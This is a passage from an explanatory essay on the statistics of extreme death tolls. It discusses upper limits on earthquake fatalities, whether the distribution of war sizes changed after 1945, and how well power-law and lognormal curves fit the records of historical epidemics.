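### Is there a largest possible toll?

Several studies support a bend. *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2015) compares how power laws with and without an upper limit fit the same kind of earthquake list, and suggests that the version without a limit may fail. *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2014) finds that a power law with an upper limit also fits seismic moments well. The 2017 paper estimates how many extreme values are missing from a list compared with a power law that has no upper limit. With the ten deadliest earthquakes removed, it estimates that 25 to 30 are missing, which implies roughly 15 to 20 for the full list. Its possible explanations include physical limits, short records and better rescue.

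We can have evidence that death tolls have an upper limit without knowing where it is. Pisarenko and Rodkin fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the logarithms of Japanese death tolls from 1900 to 2012 and obtained a maximum of 6.8 million, which they call unreal. Their tail parameter was −0.26 ± 0.11. Moving it by one standard error, with the other parameters fixed, changes the maximum to either 370 billion deaths or about 82,000, fewer than the 1923 earthquake killed.

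Rodkin and Pisarenko had earlier looked for the point at which total deaths stop growing faster than in proportion to time, and called the corresponding disaster the "characteristic maximal" one. For 1960 to 1999, it was 24,000 deaths in developed countries, about once in 30 years, and 260,000 in developing countries, about once in 65 years. They argue that averages become usable over periods longer than these.

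I doubt that this method can establish a limit. Part of it builds long periods by drawing years at random from the record, so no drawn year can be worse than the worst one recorded. The total must therefore eventually grow in proportion to time, even if the real process has no limit. The estimate of once in 65 years also comes from only 40 years of data. The Sumatra earthquake and tsunami of 2004 and the Haitian earthquake of 2010 each killed more than 260,000 people.

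The limit may also be rising as cities grow. In *Global earthquake fatalities and population*, Holzer and Savage (2013) distinguish between a steady background of deaths and catastrophic earthquakes, and find that catastrophic earthquakes occur at a rate proportional to world population. In the twentieth century, four earthquakes killed more than 100,000 people each, and seven killed more than 50,000. If the population reaches 10.1 billion in the twenty-first, they forecast 8.7 ± 3.3 earthquakes above the higher threshold and 20.5 ± 4.3 above the lower one.

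Since 2000, two earthquakes have passed the higher mark and five have passed the lower one, which is close to the forecast pace, but four of those five happened before the forecast and so hardly test it. Holzer and Savage also predict 2.57 ± 0.64 million earthquake deaths this century, assuming that each catastrophe above 100,000 deaths kills 193,000 people on average. That average is based on so few catastrophes that it could be far too low.

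### Straight lines from unlike events

Earthquakes and storms together account for only about 10% of the 38.5 million deaths in EM-DAT's list of all disasters, which also includes droughts, floods and epidemics. The α of 0.48 for the whole list therefore describes the mixture and cannot be used to predict any particular hazard.

Nishenko and Barton estimated the average number of years between American disasters of each kind, first for those with at least 10 deaths and then for those with at least 1,000. The α in each row below is calculated from those two figures, and the last row adds the four frequencies together.

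| United States | Years between disasters with 10+ deaths | Years between disasters with 1,000+ deaths | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 9 | 67 | 0.44 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | 16 | 0.45 |
| Floods | 0.5 | 250 | 1.35 |
| Tornadoes | 0.3 | 167 | 1.37 |
| All four | 0.17 | 11 | 0.92 |

None of the four hazards has a slope near 0.92. Floods and tornadoes make up 90% of the disasters with at least ten deaths, while hurricanes and earthquakes make up nearly 90% of those with at least 1,000. The combined curve bends, with an α of about 1.1 below 100 deaths and 0.7 above, but in a short record it could easily be mistaken for a straight line. Extending that line to 10,000 deaths would give one such disaster in about 94 years, compared with one in 36 from the four separate lines.

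Pooling records from different places can produce a straight line on an F-N plot even if the death tolls in no single place follow a power law. Suppose that each town in an invented region has a destructive earthquake once every 1,000 years on average, and that the earthquake always kills 5% of that town's inhabitants.

| Inhabitants | Number of places | Deaths per earthquake | Earthquakes per year with at least this many deaths |
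|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1.111 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.111 |
| 1 million | 10 | 50,000 | 0.011 |
| 10 million | 1 | 500,000 | 0.001 |

Each place can have only one death toll, yet the pooled points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of −1. The slope comes entirely from the sizes of the towns. Extending the line would predict an earthquake with five million deaths once in 10,000 years, but the region has no city of 100 million people, which such a toll would require.

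### The cap set by the largest exposed city

A real earthquake curve must also end somewhere near the largest toll that one earthquake could cause. A rough estimate of that toll is the population of the largest exposed city multiplied by the share that an earthquake could kill. For a city of 20 million, a share of 1% gives a cap of 200,000 deaths, 10% gives 2 million, and the 74% killed in Dasht-i Bayaz gives 14.8 million.

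We can calculate how each cap affects expected deaths from the formula for a straight F-N curve. We use Rodkin and Pisarenko's α of 0.71 and a rate of 1.09 earthquakes a year with at least 1,000 deaths, based on 125 in 115 years. Leaving out events above the cap, the expected toll is about 9,700 deaths a year with the lowest cap, 21,000 with the middle one and 40,000 with the highest. A cap at the world's population would give about 265,000, which is far too high for a hazard that can't reach most people at once. The earthquakes in EM-DAT killed about 22,500 people a year.

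That agreement with the middle cap may be a coincidence, and one city's population is only a rough guide. The 2004 tsunami killed people on coasts all around the Indian Ocean, so the relevant population can be much larger than any city's. Within a single city, 74% is probably too high, because its buildings vary and an earthquake doesn't shake all of them equally.

Still, an exposed population is a better basis for a cap than the worst disaster in a country's recent past. Until June 2026, the deadliest earthquake in Venezuela's modern history was one in 1967 that killed 240 people. The June 2026 toll is 21 times as high. A longer record would have given some warning, because it would have included the 1812 Venezuelan earthquake, which Reuters lists among the ten deadliest in Latin America.

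## Wars: deciding whether the curve has changed over time

No war since 1945 has come close to the death toll of either World War. If large wars have become less likely, a curve drawn from two centuries of wars exaggerates the present danger, much as a curve for all of Britain's train accidents since 1967 does. If the world has only been lucky, the curve still applies. Researchers who disagree about which is true have worked mostly from the same list of 95 wars.

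### Richardson's law

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson gathered statistics on "deadly quarrels" of every size, from murders to world wars. He claimed that the sizes of wars from 1820 to 1945 followed a power law, which researchers now call Richardson's law, and that new wars broke out at random at a constant average rate. Statisticians call this combination a stationary model because neither the distribution of sizes nor the average rate changes over time.

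Clauset tested both claims on the Correlates of War list, which covers wars between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The power law above 7,061 deaths (α = 0.53 ± 0.07) passes the goodness-of-fit test easily (p = 0.78). The constant rate passes only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.13 against the usual cutoff of 0.1. However, wars between the same two countries come in clusters. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, found that the gaps between such wars also follow a power law.

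The 95% range for α is about 0.39 to 0.67. Allowing for uncertainty about the threshold widens it to about 0.37 to 0.76, which is still below 1. So if the power law holds, the largest wars account for most of the expected battle deaths.

The Second World War affects the average far more than the slope, as does the largest disaster in the invented record. Its 16.6 million battle deaths are about 2,100 times the median of 7,900 that Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) give in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. Leaving the war out raises α only to about 0.56, yet it had nearly five times as many battle deaths as all 38 interstate wars on the list since 1946 combined.

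### Testing the long peace

In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace". In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it was part of a much broader decline in violence. Pinker accepts that war sizes have a heavy tail. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel quote him as saying that a war with 100 million deaths is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

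His critics include Clauset, Cirillo and Taleb, and the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who wrote *Only the Dead* (2019). They accept that fewer people have died in battle since 1945. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) had already documented a significant fall in that risk. But they argue that when the tail is this heavy, an unchanged process will often go for decades without a huge war.

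To test this, Clauset counted "large" wars, meaning the deadliest quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The long peace looks remarkable compared with the period of the World Wars but not with the nineteenth century, at least on this list.

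Clauset then simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes. He kept the starting dates of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. A period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars appeared in 62% of the simulated histories, and a period as violent as 1914 to 1939 appeared in 11%.

The 62% is the chance of finding such a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years, including the nineteenth century, when the list has fewer wars per year. For 1940 to 2003 in particular, the list has 39 wars, so we would expect about ten to be large, and the chance of five or fewer is only about 5%. However, people became interested in those years because they were peaceful, so 5% overstates the evidence for a change. The fairest figure is probably between the two.

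Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence of a change. He continued the simulations into the future at the historical rate of new wars and assumed that the real world would continue to have one large war every 12.8 years. The difference between the simulations and this assumed record became statistically significant after about another century. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018), the original journal article, gives a range of 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the difference would become significant only a few decades earlier.

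He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as where wars happened and who fought in them, might shorten the wait. The assumption that no large wars would occur has already failed, because the war in Ukraine is far above the threshold.

### Why failing to reject the old curve proves little

A test that fails to reject an unchanging curve would often fail to reject a changing one too. Clauset acknowledges that he cannot rule out a change, but argues that there can't have been a dramatic one.

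A fairly large change could have gone undetected, though. Suppose that α was 0.53 until 1965 and 0.70 afterwards. Any war above the threshold would then have become almost four times less likely to grow as deadly as the Second World War. The list has 37 wars above the threshold before that date and 14 after it. With so few, a standard test would detect the change only about one time in seven.

In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) consider a more extreme hypothesis, that wars with more than five million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. No later war has come close to that size, so we cannot reject this hypothesis from the record either, even though it removes the most dangerous part of the curve.

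They also calculate how surprising it is that no war after 1945 has been as large as the First World War. A broader list that includes civil wars has 362 wars up to 1945, two of which were at least that large. If each of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 had the same 2-in-362 chance of growing that large, the chance that none would do so is 31%, which is too high to reject the hypothesis that the risk stayed the same. But if such wars had become almost impossible, the chance of seeing none would be close to 100%. Someone who started out thinking that the two hypotheses were equally likely should now put about 76% on the hypothesis that wars have changed.

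Cirillo and Taleb's study has a related problem, because a change late in the record is easy to miss unless we test for it separately. They collected 565 wars from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans onwards, fitted one heavy-tailed model to all of them, and could not reject it. They concluded that "there is no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk". Spagat and van Weezel illustrate this with a fair coin tossed 500 times, followed by a coin with a 30% chance of heads tossed 65 times. We would expect about 270 heads in total, which is normal for 565 tosses of a fair coin. But we would expect only 19 or 20 heads in the last 65 tosses, and a fair coin gives so few only about one time in a thousand.

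Spagat and van Weezel add that Cirillo and Taleb have not let other researchers examine their data. Cirillo and Taleb's total of 565 wars also seems low, because the list that Spagat and van Weezel use has 574 since 1816 alone, with what look like similar criteria for inclusion. Many older wars are probably missing from Cirillo and Taleb's data.

Spagat and colleagues also criticise both Clauset and Braumoeller for relying on a power law, an objection that applies even if the Correlates of War figures are correct. They find that a lognormal fits the interstate wars above the threshold about as well as a power law. A more flexible curve, the generalized gamma, fits the entire list considerably better than either, but like the fits to energy accidents, that comparison mostly reflects the small events. The lognormal result matters more because it means the narrow range for α is reliable only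 if the power law is right.

### Searching for the year of the change

The studies above used a dividing year chosen in advance, usually around the end of the Second World War. In a change-point analysis, researchers compare the wars before and after every possible year to find the year where the two groups differ most.

The statistician Nils Lid Hjort, in a post for the University of Oslo, applied this method to the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold. He found the clearest break in 1965, when the Vietnam War escalated. He estimated density exponents of 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it, which correspond to α values of 0.45 and 0.93. With an α of 0.45, about one in 33 wars above the threshold would be at least as deadly as the Second World War, compared with about one in 1,300 with an α of 0.93.

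Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, but his averages and group sizes imply about 0.018. Swapping the two groups' degrees of freedom in the test gives 0.007, which may explain the discrepancy. Both values are calculated as if he had chosen 1965 in advance. If we instead search the middle 70% of the list for the best dividing point, a standard approximation suggests that about three in ten records with no real change would show a break at least as clear. Hjort also notes that a general test for any kind of change does not reject a constant curve, while a version tuned to this kind of break gives a p-value of 0.06.

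The later slope is also very uncertain because it comes from only 14 wars. The 95% range for α after 1965 runs from about 0.51 to 1.47. The lower end is close to Clauset's estimate for the full period, and the upper end would mean that smaller wars account for most of the expected deaths.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled all 95 wars instead of only those in the tail, and the most likely year of change moved to 1950. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between earlier and later wars was clear. Including the smaller wars adds data, but it also lets a change among them affect the result. In Hjort's earlier post, the median war had 11,808 battle deaths before 1945 and 5,330 afterwards, but that fall is weak evidence about the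 frequency of wars a thousand times larger.

Other researchers allowed for more than one break. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) describes Hjort's original search as restrictive because it assumed only one. According to Spagat and colleagues, the 2019 study also found a change around 1950, another around 1910, and possible ones in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. With so many candidates, it is hard to know which period best represents the present.

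Spagat and colleagues think historical evidence supports 1950 as the date of the change. They argue that the Korean War taught the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their conflicts limited, because each side's attempt to take over the other half of Korea ended in disaster. Evidence like this can make a date more plausible than the death tolls alone would, but historians could also have found reasons for a change in 1945 or 1965.

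### Deaths as a share of the world's population

The case for a decline looks much stronger if we divide each war's death toll by the world population at the time. Spagat and van Weezel calculate that the First World War killed 499 of every 100,000 people and the Second World War killed 781. The next deadliest by this measure, the American Civil War, killed 52.

They chose many different war sizes and, for each one, tested whether wars at least that large had become a smaller share of all wars. With 1945 as the dividing year, they never came close to rejecting the hypothesis that the process was unchanged. With 1950, they rejected it for a wide range of sizes, often at the 1% level. The results differ because the Korean War and the later phase of the Chinese Civil War both began between those dates, and moving them to the earlier period puts all eight of the largest wars there. Without the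 adjustment for population, the evidence for a decline mostly disappears.

Clauset objects to dividing the size of wars by the world's population because doing so assumes that wars should grow in proportion to population. Under that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. He argues that little evidence supports such a relationship, and that population has grown so much that dividing by it almost always produces an apparent decline.

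We can estimate the size of this effect from the slope. The world had about 1.26 billion people in 1850 and 6.07 billion in 2000, so a war in 2000 had to kill 4.8 times as many people to kill the same share. With an α of 0.53, wars that large are about 2.3 times rarer. The frequency of wars that kill a given share of humanity would therefore have fallen by more than half even if the absolute sizes of wars had not changed.

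Both measures are useful, but for different purposes. A person's chance of dying in a war depends on the share of the population killed. An F-N curve in numbers of deaths needs absolute tolls, so a fall in deaths per person is not a reason to lower it. Spagat and van Weezel agree that the distribution of war sizes per person may have changed while the distribution of absolute sizes stayed the same.

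Richardson had noticed something similar. He expected the number of wars to increase as the population grew, but found a slight decrease. He said this suggested, but did not prove, that people had become less warlike.

Even longer records leave it unclear whether the curve has changed. GiveWell (2015) estimated deaths per person from major atrocities in each century since the fifth century BC. The thirteenth and seventeenth centuries seem to have been at least as deadly as the twentieth, but that ranking depends on very rough death tolls for a few events.

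### Which wars and which deaths to count

The Correlates of War interstate list makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Before 1920, it includes a war only if Britain or France had recognised the states on both sides. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also omits the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars.

Spagat and colleagues instead use Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. These are wars in which organised armies fought each other directly and at least 500 people died in battle, whether or not other countries recognised the two sides. The rates below come from their totals.

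| Wars in Project Mars | Per year, 1800–1950 | Per year, 1951–2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.34 | 0.80 | −40% |
| More than 4,178 killed in action | 0.65 | 0.46 | −29% |
| More than 100,000 killed in action | 0.066 | 0.066 | −1% |

The total number of wars has fallen too much for chance to be a plausible explanation. Spagat and colleagues estimate that, if the rate had not changed, the chance of so few wars after 1950 would be less than one in 10,000. For wars above the median size of 4,178, the chance is about 3%.

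But wars that killed more than 100,000 people were just as frequent after 1950 as before. The F-N curve has fallen at its left end but hardly moved at 100,000 deaths. If the curve is as flat as Clauset estimates, a decline in smaller wars does little to reduce expected deaths. The last row includes only four wars since 1950, too few to rule out a large change in either direction. Spagat and colleagues note that their tests have less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% slowdown even for wars above the median size, and a lower chance for larger wars.

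Another problem is that these lists mostly count people killed in battle. Lacina and Gleditsch (2005), in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*, distinguish between combatant deaths, battle deaths and war deaths, and warn that people often compare figures that don't measure the same thing. The usual lists give 910,084 battle deaths for the Korean War, for example, but including deaths from famine could raise its toll to five or six million. Project Mars gives about 100,000 killed in action for the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, while historians estimate its total deaths in the tens of millions.

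If every war's total toll were six times its battle deaths, the curve would move to the right without changing slope, and the frequency of wars above any given toll would be about 2.6 times as high. But the Taiping Rebellion's total toll was more than a hundred times its battle deaths, so we can't assume that the curves for total deaths and battle deaths have the same slope.

The multiplier has probably also fallen over time. In every war the United States fought before the Second World War, more of its military personnel died of disease than from enemy action. Spagat and colleagues therefore argue that counting only battle deaths hides part of the decline. But better medicine now saves many wounded soldiers who would once have died, so battle deaths can fall even if the fighting is just as intense.

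### How a war becomes large

Individual attacks have a steeper curve than whole wars. Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, found density exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5 for deaths per attack, which give an α between 1.5 and 2.5. With slopes that steep, most deaths within a war come from its many smaller attacks, even though a few very large wars cause most deaths across all wars.

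A war can become enormous because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or escalates. Clauset and colleagues compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths in a war by the previous year's to get an "escalation factor", which is 2 if deaths doubled.

The most common factor was 1, meaning no change in annual deaths, partly because the database often divides a war's total evenly between years. In any additional year of war, annual deaths had about a 10% chance of at least roughly doubling and a 1% chance of increasing tenfold or more. Decreases by the same factors were about equally likely.

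Their model draws a first-year toll, a duration and a series of escalation factors at random from historical values. Suppose a war kills 1,000 people in its first year, and the yearly toll is then multiplied by 3, 1 and 2 in turn. The yearly tolls are 1,000, 3,000, 3,000 and 6,000, for a total of 13,000. Without escalation, the same four-year war would kill 4,000. Because the factors multiply, a few large ones in a row can turn a small war into a huge one.

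For civil wars, this model closely matches the distribution of total deaths. A version without escalation produces too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths but enough of the very largest ones, so the tail alone would not have shown that escalation matters. Clauset and colleagues consider the simpler model's match in the tail misleading, because it ignores the tendency of large civil wars to become less deadly.

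That tendency begins at about 500 battle deaths a year and strengthens as the toll rises. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a civil war may run out of people willing or able to fight, since it is confined to one country and rebels usually can't tax or conscript as a state can. States can mobilise far more resources, and their alliances can bring other countries into the war. Foreign support may also allow a civil war to keep growing. The Greek Civil War, in which other countries intervened heavily, caused 154,000 battle deaths in a population of 7.4 million.

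Large interstate wars showed no tendency to become more or less deadly from one year to the next. If that is right, a war that has already killed a million people is as likely to escalate as a much smaller one. But the evidence comes from only 97 yearly changes in 18 wars, so a moderate tendency to de-escalate could easily have gone undetected.

Because there is so little data on interstate wars, Clauset and colleagues used the escalation factors of civil wars and removed the link between a war's size and its tendency to de-escalate. They also used the shorter durations of interstate wars and multiplied the first-year tolls by 20. The model produced sizes close to those of the 95 wars since 1823, but slightly too few of the largest wars. Applying two escalation factors per year instead of one gave a better match. Without escalation, the model could not produce the large interstate wars.

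The model can produce wars as large as the World Wars, even though all of its escalation factors come from the years of the long peace. This doesn't show that the danger is unchanged, because the model matched a record that includes the World Wars only with much larger first-year tolls and faster escalation. The same model would still fit the older record if the wars most likely to grow that large had become rarer or easier to contain after 1945.

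## Epidemics: fitting a record with most events missing

The best-known list of epidemics leaves out most of them, so it is probably less complete than lists of wars. Cirillo and Taleb assembled it in the spring of 2020, mainly from Wikipedia. It contains 72 epidemics that killed more than 1,000 people each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19.

The epidemics on the list have a median death toll of 76,000 and a mean of 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the roughly 351 million total deaths. Together with the Plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS, it accounts for 82%. Some of these tolls are little better than guesses. The figure used for the Spanish flu is the midpoint of a range from 17 million to 100 million.

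### A slope with a wide margin

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. They estimated a tail index ξ of 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which gives an α of about 0.62 and a rough 95% range for α of 0.38 to 1.66. The largest epidemics probably account for most of the expected deaths, but this fit alone can't rule out a slope steeper than −1.

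In a footnote, Cirillo and Taleb allow that more data might make the mean finite. They prefer to treat it as infinite because of two plots, a Hill plot and one that tracks the largest epidemic's share of all deaths. To check their estimate of ξ, they made 10,000 copies of the list and changed every toll at random by up to 20%. ξ stayed above 1 in every copy, with a standard deviation of only 0.10. It also stayed above 1 when they removed between one and seven epidemics at random.

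These checks show that small errors in the tolls, or the loss of a few entries, would not change the estimate much. The standard error of 0.52 measures how much the estimate might have differed if history had produced a different 25 large epidemics, which the checks do not test. It is five times the spread in the first check. An error of 20% is also small compared with the disagreement about the Spanish flu's toll.

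### Power law or lognormal

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2021) fitted a pure power law to the same list. The fitting method set a threshold of 33,100 deaths, which 43 epidemics exceed, and gave an α of 0.344 with a standard error of about 0.05. This makes the curve much flatter than an α of 0.62 does, and the estimate looks much more certain.

Most of the difference arises because Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve gets steeper as deaths increase. Its slope is −0.17 at 200,000 deaths, −0.40 at a million and −0.59 at ten million. A straight line that starts at 33,100 deaths averages the flat part with the steeper part. When Corral raised the threshold to about 360,000, α rose to 0.45, and at the highest thresholds it passed 1. He thinks this rise is evidence against a power law, but α passes 1 only when three or four epidemics remain, so that part of the rise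 is very weak evidence.

A lognormal would also produce a rising α, because its curve keeps getting steeper. Corral fitted a lognormal, truncated below 1,000 deaths, to all 72 epidemics, and its p-value in the goodness-of-fit test was 0.94. The power law's p-value was 0.20, but Corral's method picks the lowest threshold at which the p-value reaches 0.20, so comparing the two is unfair to the power law. Still, the lognormal describes all 72 epidemics with two parameters, while the power law leaves out 29 of them.

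We can compare the three fitted curves by calculating what share of epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths should reach each toll.

| Deaths | In the record | Cirillo and Taleb's curve | Corral's lognormal | Corral's power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25% | 22% | 21% | 18% |
| 10 million | 8.3% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| 100 million | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 1 billion | none | 0.40% | 0.25% | 1.7% |

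Up to 100 million deaths, the lognormal is almost identical to Cirillo and Taleb's curve, even though the lognormal has a finite mean and theirs does not. The pure power law differs from both. At these sizes, whether the curve can bend near the threshold matters more than whether its far tail is a true power law.

The lognormal has a finite mean, but with Corral's parameters, about 56% of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more than 8 billion people. So the lognormal also needs a cap before its mean is useful.

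Corral also applied the test that compares the standard deviation of the logarithms with their mean. For the 21 largest epidemics, the lognormal was not significantly better than the power law. Once he included epidemics with fewer than about 364,000 deaths, the test rejected the power law. Someone who favours a power law could reply that it holds only above that death toll.

To test whether such a pattern is evidence of a power law, Corral simulated records of 72 epidemics from his lognormal. In these records, too, a power law fit the largest events. The number of events it fit ranged from 3 to 68 and averaged 23, so the 21 in the real record is about what a lognormal would produce.

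### Two plots that fit both curves

Corral also questions two of the plots that Cirillo and Taleb use as evidence of a power-law tail. One shows the mean excess, the average number of deaths beyond a threshold among the epidemics that pass it. The 18 epidemics with at least a million deaths killed 19 million people on average, so the mean excess at one million is about 18 million. For a power law with a finite mean, the mean excess increases linearly with the threshold, and Cirillo and Taleb see roughly that pattern.

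Corral objects that the mean excess doesn't exist if α is below 1. The plotted values then depend on the few largest epidemics that happen to be in the record, and there is no theoretical shape to compare them with. The plot therefore can't support an α below 1. His simulated lognormal records produced similar plots.

The other plot takes the epidemics in date order and shows the largest toll so far as a share of all deaths so far. This maximum-to-sum ratio should eventually approach zero if the mean is finite. It is 65% just after the Black Death and 39% at the end of the list. Cirillo and Taleb take its failure to approach zero as a sign that the mean is infinite.

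But the ratio can approach zero very slowly. Corral arranged the epidemics in each simulated record so that their size ranks followed the same order as in the real list, with the largest eleventh, where the Black Death comes. The ratios varied widely between simulations, and the real record looked like one of the simulated ones. None of the simulated ratios reached zero after 72 epidemics, although the lognormal has a finite mean.

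Corral's later paper, *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024), argues that the shortage of very large epidemics is a bigger problem than infinite means. It compares several power laws with an α of 0.62 that use different methods to limit deaths to the world's population. Most are nearly identical up to a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. Corral concludes that trying to calculate the mean is pointless and that people should assess the risk in other ways.

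### Why epidemic sizes might follow a power law

A theory of how epidemics grow might help settle the question if the death tolls can't. Corral considers a simple model in which each infected person infects R others on average and a fixed share of the infected die. If R is below 1, the epidemic dies out and large tolls are extremely rare. If R is above 1, the epidemic either dies out early by chance or keeps growing without limit. The death tolls follow a power law, with an α of 0.5, only when R is exactly 1.

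Few diseases would start with an R of exactly 1, but as deaths rise, people avoid each other and governments intervene, which pushes R down towards 1. Corral thinks this could plausibly produce a power law for large epidemics, though he regards the model as highly idealised. If a few people infect very many others, for example, α could be higher than 0.5.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, start from growth rates instead. An epidemic that grows exponentially for a fixed time reaches a size proportional to e^r, where r is its total growth. Suppose r varies between epidemics and follows an exponential distribution, so that the chance of exceeding any value r is e^(−λr). The chance that e^r exceeds x is then

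e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ)

This is a power law with α equal to λ. A small error in r also produces a large error in the death toll, so they think single forecasts of a pandemic's toll are nearly useless.

If r instead follows a bell curve, the same reasoning gives a lognormal. To choose between the two, we would need to know how often the highest growth rates occur, and those are again the rarest cases.

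### What the list leaves out

The list has only one epidemic, the Black Death, between a smallpox epidemic that began in Japan in 735 and the sweating sickness that began in England in 1485. It has eleven after 2000, or about one every two years. Nine of those eleven killed about 11,000 people or fewer, and an epidemic of that size in the tenth century would probably have left no trace.

Large epidemics are missing too. The list has six epidemics from before 1485 that killed at least 200,000 people and 19 since then, although the earlier period is more than three times as long. The world had fewer people in the earlier period, so some of this difference may be real. In a single history of Spain's plagues, published in 1803, Corral also found ten epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people but aren't on the list.

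Missing epidemics change the slope if small ones are more likely to be missing than large ones. If an epidemic ten times as large is 2.5 times as likely to enter the record, the recorded α is 0.4 lower than the true one, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. A true α of 1.02 would then appear as 0.62. If that ratio held from 200,000 deaths up to the Black Death, the list would contain only about 7% of epidemics with 200,000 deaths. That seems too low for recent centuries, though perhaps not for the Middle Ages. If the list contained 27% of them, a true α of 0.82 would appear as 0.62.

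John Ioannidis and other critics of pandemic forecasts accused Cirillo and Taleb of selection bias, arguing that their list left out tens of millions of tiny outbreaks that must have happened. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value theory is deliberately limited to the largest events. They are right that omitting tiny outbreaks doesn't harm a fit that starts at 200,000 deaths. But they also claimed that the list probably contains most, if not all, epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, which is very hard to believe. They also treated the power law as established and didn't address Corral's lognormal.

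They also drew nine random subsets of 30 epidemics from the list and found that α stayed roughly the same. Resampling can't correct for missing events, because an epidemic that nobody recorded can't appear in any subset. If the full list has too few small epidemics, so will most of the subsets, and their slopes will be too flat by a similar amount. The earlier check, which removed a few epidemics at random, has the same limitation.

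Corral also tried a shorter period with a steadier record, 1485 to 2000, which has 50 epidemics, or about one per decade. Above a threshold of 13,800 deaths, α was 0.325, almost the same as the 0.344 for the full list, even though the shorter list excludes the Black Death. The lognormal fit changed more, and its mean, without a cap, fell from about 26 million deaths to 9 million.

Missing epidemics may still affect the fit even though the slope is stable. Corral suggests that the two lists may be incomplete to a similar degree. Eight of the ten missing Spanish epidemics fall between 1485 and 2000, so even the steadier part of the list has large gaps.

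### Deaths per person per year

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) listed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with usable death tolls for 182. Cirillo and Taleb's list has only 37 that began in those years. Marani and colleagues stopped in 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics. They also merged overlapping epidemics of the same disease, so that each entry was a new outbreak.

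They measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning its deaths divided by its duration and by the world's population when it began. Calculating intensities from the tolls, dates and populations in Cirillo and Taleb's list shows that this measure can put epidemics in a very different order.

| Epidemic | Deaths | Duration in years | Deaths per 1,000 people alive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1331–1353 | 137.5 million | 23 | 15.3 |
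| Plague in Naples, 1656–1658 | 1.25 million | 3 | 0.69 |
| Third plague pandemic, 1855–1960 | 18.5 million | 106 | 0.14 |
| Spanish flu, 1918–1920 | 58.5 million | 3 | 8.5 |

The third plague pandemic killed 15 times as many people as the plague in Naples but was only a fifth as intense. It is therefore one of the largest epidemics on a curve of total deaths but a moderate one on a curve of intensity. Intensity may better measure the strain on hospitals, which depends on how many people fall ill at once.

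Marani and colleagues also chose intensity because it has no fixed upper limit. Total deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, but an epidemic could kill the same number of people in less time. They therefore didn't have to choose a cap when fitting the curve, though the population limit applies again when anyone converts intensities back into deaths.

A generalized Pareto distribution fitted the intensities well over almost four orders of magnitude, with a ξ of 1.40, or an α of 0.71. The fit uses 151 epidemics, so the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 for ξ and a 95% range of roughly 0.56 to 0.98 for α. This range is much narrower than Cirillo and Taleb's and just excludes 1.

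This slope is for intensity, however, and to convert it into a slope for deaths we would need to know how duration varies with intensity. If more intense epidemics also last longer, the curve for deaths is flatter, and if they end sooner, it may be steeper. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, the two slopes are similar. Fitting a power law to the 20 most intense epidemics gives an α of about 0.48, close to Corral's 0.45 for the 21 deadliest.

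The frequency of epidemics varied much more than the shape of the curve. Marani and colleagues estimated that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu would occur once in 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around 1918, but only once in 400 years at the rate from 2000 to 2019. They assumed that the shape never changed, so the whole difference comes from fewer new epidemics. They warned that new diseases may be emerging more often, and that a threefold increase would shorten the 400-year interval to 127 years.

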